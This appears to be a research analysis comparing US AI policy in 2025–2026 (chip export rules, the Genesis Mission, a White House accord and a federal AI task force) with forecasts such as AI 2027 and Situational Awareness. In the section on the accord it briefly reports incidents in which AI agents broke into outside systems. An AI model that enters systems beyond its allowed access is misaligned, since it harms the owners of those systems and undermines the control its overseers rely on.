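American policy on chip exports loosened overall, though not steadily. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In May it dropped a Biden administration rule that would have limited AI chip sales to most countries. It allowed H20 sales to China again in the summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

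In January 2026, the Commerce Department set the terms for chip sales to China. Chinese buyers can receive at most half as many chips as American customers buy, and an outside laboratory has to test the chips first. Orders later stalled, so few chips may have shipped under these terms.

If the sales go ahead, they would help Chinese developers more than they hurt American ones. A million H200s would increase China's compute by more than a third. Epoch AI's totals imply that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025, and if sales grow 2.5-fold, they would sell about 33 million in 2026. Even if every H200 sent to China left everyone else with one fewer chip of equal power, the loss would be 3% of 2026 sales, or 12 days of growth at that rate.

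In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which Intel was already due to receive under earlier programs. The stake could matter for AI if it helps Intel expand its advanced packaging, which is in short supply. News organizations reported talks in 2026 about further government equity stakes. A stake gives the government a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but it increases chip production only if the company receives new money and can find suppliers to spend it with.

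### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science, is the program with the closest official link to the Manhattan Project. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines its supercomputers, government data and AI models, and to use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

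The order gave the department only 90 days to list the computing it could use and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one problem. The department has since unveiled the platform. But the order provides no funding, and it repeatedly makes the work subject to "available appropriations".

The Department of Energy first funded the Genesis Mission from its existing budget. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026) describes $320 million in investments announced in December 2025 and a later call for research teams that offered more than $293 million. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to larger projects and $96 million to early-career researchers. The program had 297 projects after its first year, according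 to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

For the 2027 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion to build AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories. At Dean's price of about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy at most 80,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI had in 2025. The Department of Energy would take this money, too, from unspent infrastructure funds. The same request would cut $1.1 billion from the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic research in physics. Together, the two changes would add only $89 million.

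Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft offers up to about $468 million for related work across three offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, so the department was still funded at the previous year's level. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, called it "a decade-long endeavor" and said a lack of funding limits its impact. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

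FedScoop reports other, larger commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 agencies and another $2.5 billion from companies in computing, access to models and other help. The total of $7.5 billion is about 1% of what the four cloud companies expect to spend in 2026. If all of it were spent on extra chips in a single year, it would bring chip supply forward by about four days.

AI companies are also lending some of their computing power to scientists working on other problems, whereas in *AI 2027* and in Berg and Ho's estimate, the state collects computing power so that one project can build more capable AI. The scientists' work might eventually speed up AI through better chip designs or cheaper fusion power, but not within the year or two that these forecasts cover.

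### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Federal policy in 2026 focused more on security after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. An order issued that year provides for voluntary evaluation of new models and early government access to them. Early access would give officials a better idea of what AI can do. It could delay a release if the company waited for the evaluation results, but the company wouldn't have to wait because the program is voluntary.

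On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments on internal controls and audits are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can still shape what courts and regulators later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

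The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. They might slow research a little, but they could also prevent longer stoppages like the one at OpenAI in September.

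On September 29, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arnold & Porter note that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A federal "super intelligence" program is therefore not necessarily an attempt to build superintelligence as forecasters define it.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It is a task force, not a new branch of the military like the Space Force, which Trump had cited as his model. It "will not function as an AI research laboratory", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

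The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Under its charter, it is also to review how companies report breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. In *AI 2027*, a White House staffer drafts the memo on nationalizing OpenBrain that same month.

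Clayton's reasons resemble Aschenbrenner's. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that being first would also help the country deal with AI's dangers. The administration has concluded from this that it should avoid strict regulation, whereas Aschenbrenner concluded that the government should run the project.

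### Whether any measure changed the pace

None of these measures consolidated compute. No company had to hand over chips to a competitor, and the six signatories of the Accord still develop or sell AI separately.

A small effect on speed is harder to rule out, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without the measures. The tax law is the measure most likely to have had one. If the four companies would otherwise have spent $78 billion less in 2026, and suppliers would have made proportionally fewer chips, the law brought chip supply forward by about six weeks, which is equivalent to about three weeks of total progress. The real effect was probably much smaller, because shortages of chips, power and buildings constrained these companies more than a lack of cash did.

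The overall trend in new computing capacity shows no sign of a government speedup either. Growth has been slower since 2024 than it was in 2023, though this doesn't rule out a modest federal contribution.

Immigration policy may slow AI progress slightly. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A large laboratory can easily pay that for a leading researcher, but start-ups will find it harder. The fee could also lead some students to build their careers elsewhere. Any effect on AI progress would take years to appear.

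### The forecasts compared with events

| Measure assumed | Assumed date | Nearest real event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in Washington (*Situational Awareness*) | 2026 or 2027 | Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | On time, but has led only to a task force |
| Government AGI project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027 or 2028 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Applies AI to science |
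| Trillions of dollars from Congress (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027 or later | Senate draft of $468 million, November 2026 | Thousands of times smaller |
| Defense contract with the leading company (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Contracts with four companies, mid-2025 | Over a year earlier, with no single favorite |
| Memo on nationalization (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | Task force report, due February 2027 | Contents unknown |
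| DPA plan to move data centers (*AI 2027*) | August 2027 | DPA threat against Anthropic, February 2026 | Concerned terms of use, not chips |
| Oversight Committee with officials on it (*AI 2027*) | October 2027 | Board committees under the Accord, due January 2027 | Each company has its own |
| Merger giving one company 50% of compute (*AI 2027*) | November 2027 | None | Date has not arrived |
| Spending of $244 billion a year (Berg and Ho) | From January 2025 | Over $5 billion committed to Genesis | About 2% of one year's budget |
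| Compulsory testing of models (*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*) | 2027 | Evaluation order, 2026 | Voluntary |
| Tighter chip export controls (one future in Anthropic's *2028*) | Before 2028 | H200 decision, December 2025 | Controls became looser |

Berg and Ho's schedule is one of the few American assumptions that have clearly failed, although they offered it as a calculation, not a prediction. Their project needed three years of spending before the end of 2027, and no such spending began. If it started in January 2027, it would finish around the end of 2029, when they expected private companies to reach a run of the same size anyway. Better chips would give the late project about 1.7 times as much computing power for its money, so it would lead the companies by four or five months instead of two years. A government could still seize or buy existing chips, so the speedup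 from consolidation remains possible.

Aschenbrenner's earliest date for a government project to be running, late 2026, has also passed. His main forecast of 2027 or 2028 could still come true, and he was right that officials would become alarmed around this time. The Chinese nationalization in *AI 2027* did not begin in mid-2026 as forecast. This is a clearer failure than any of the scenario's forecasts about the US, where it has the companies staying separate until November 2027.

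*AI 2027* has so far been less accurate about how the US government would choose its partners. In the scenario, the White House favors OpenBrain over its competitors by July 2027. The real government signed contracts with four laboratories, fell out with one, and later made the same agreement with six companies at once. It could still pick a favorite, but it would first have to move away from treating several companies alike.

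The scenario's later dates may also need adjusting for slower progress in AI, since its officials react to what the models can do. If AI advances at 75% of the scenario's pace, as the AI Futures Project's grades suggest, the events of August 2027 would happen in about May 2028 and the merger in about September 2028. On that schedule, it would not yet count against the forecast if no merger had happened by the end of 2027.
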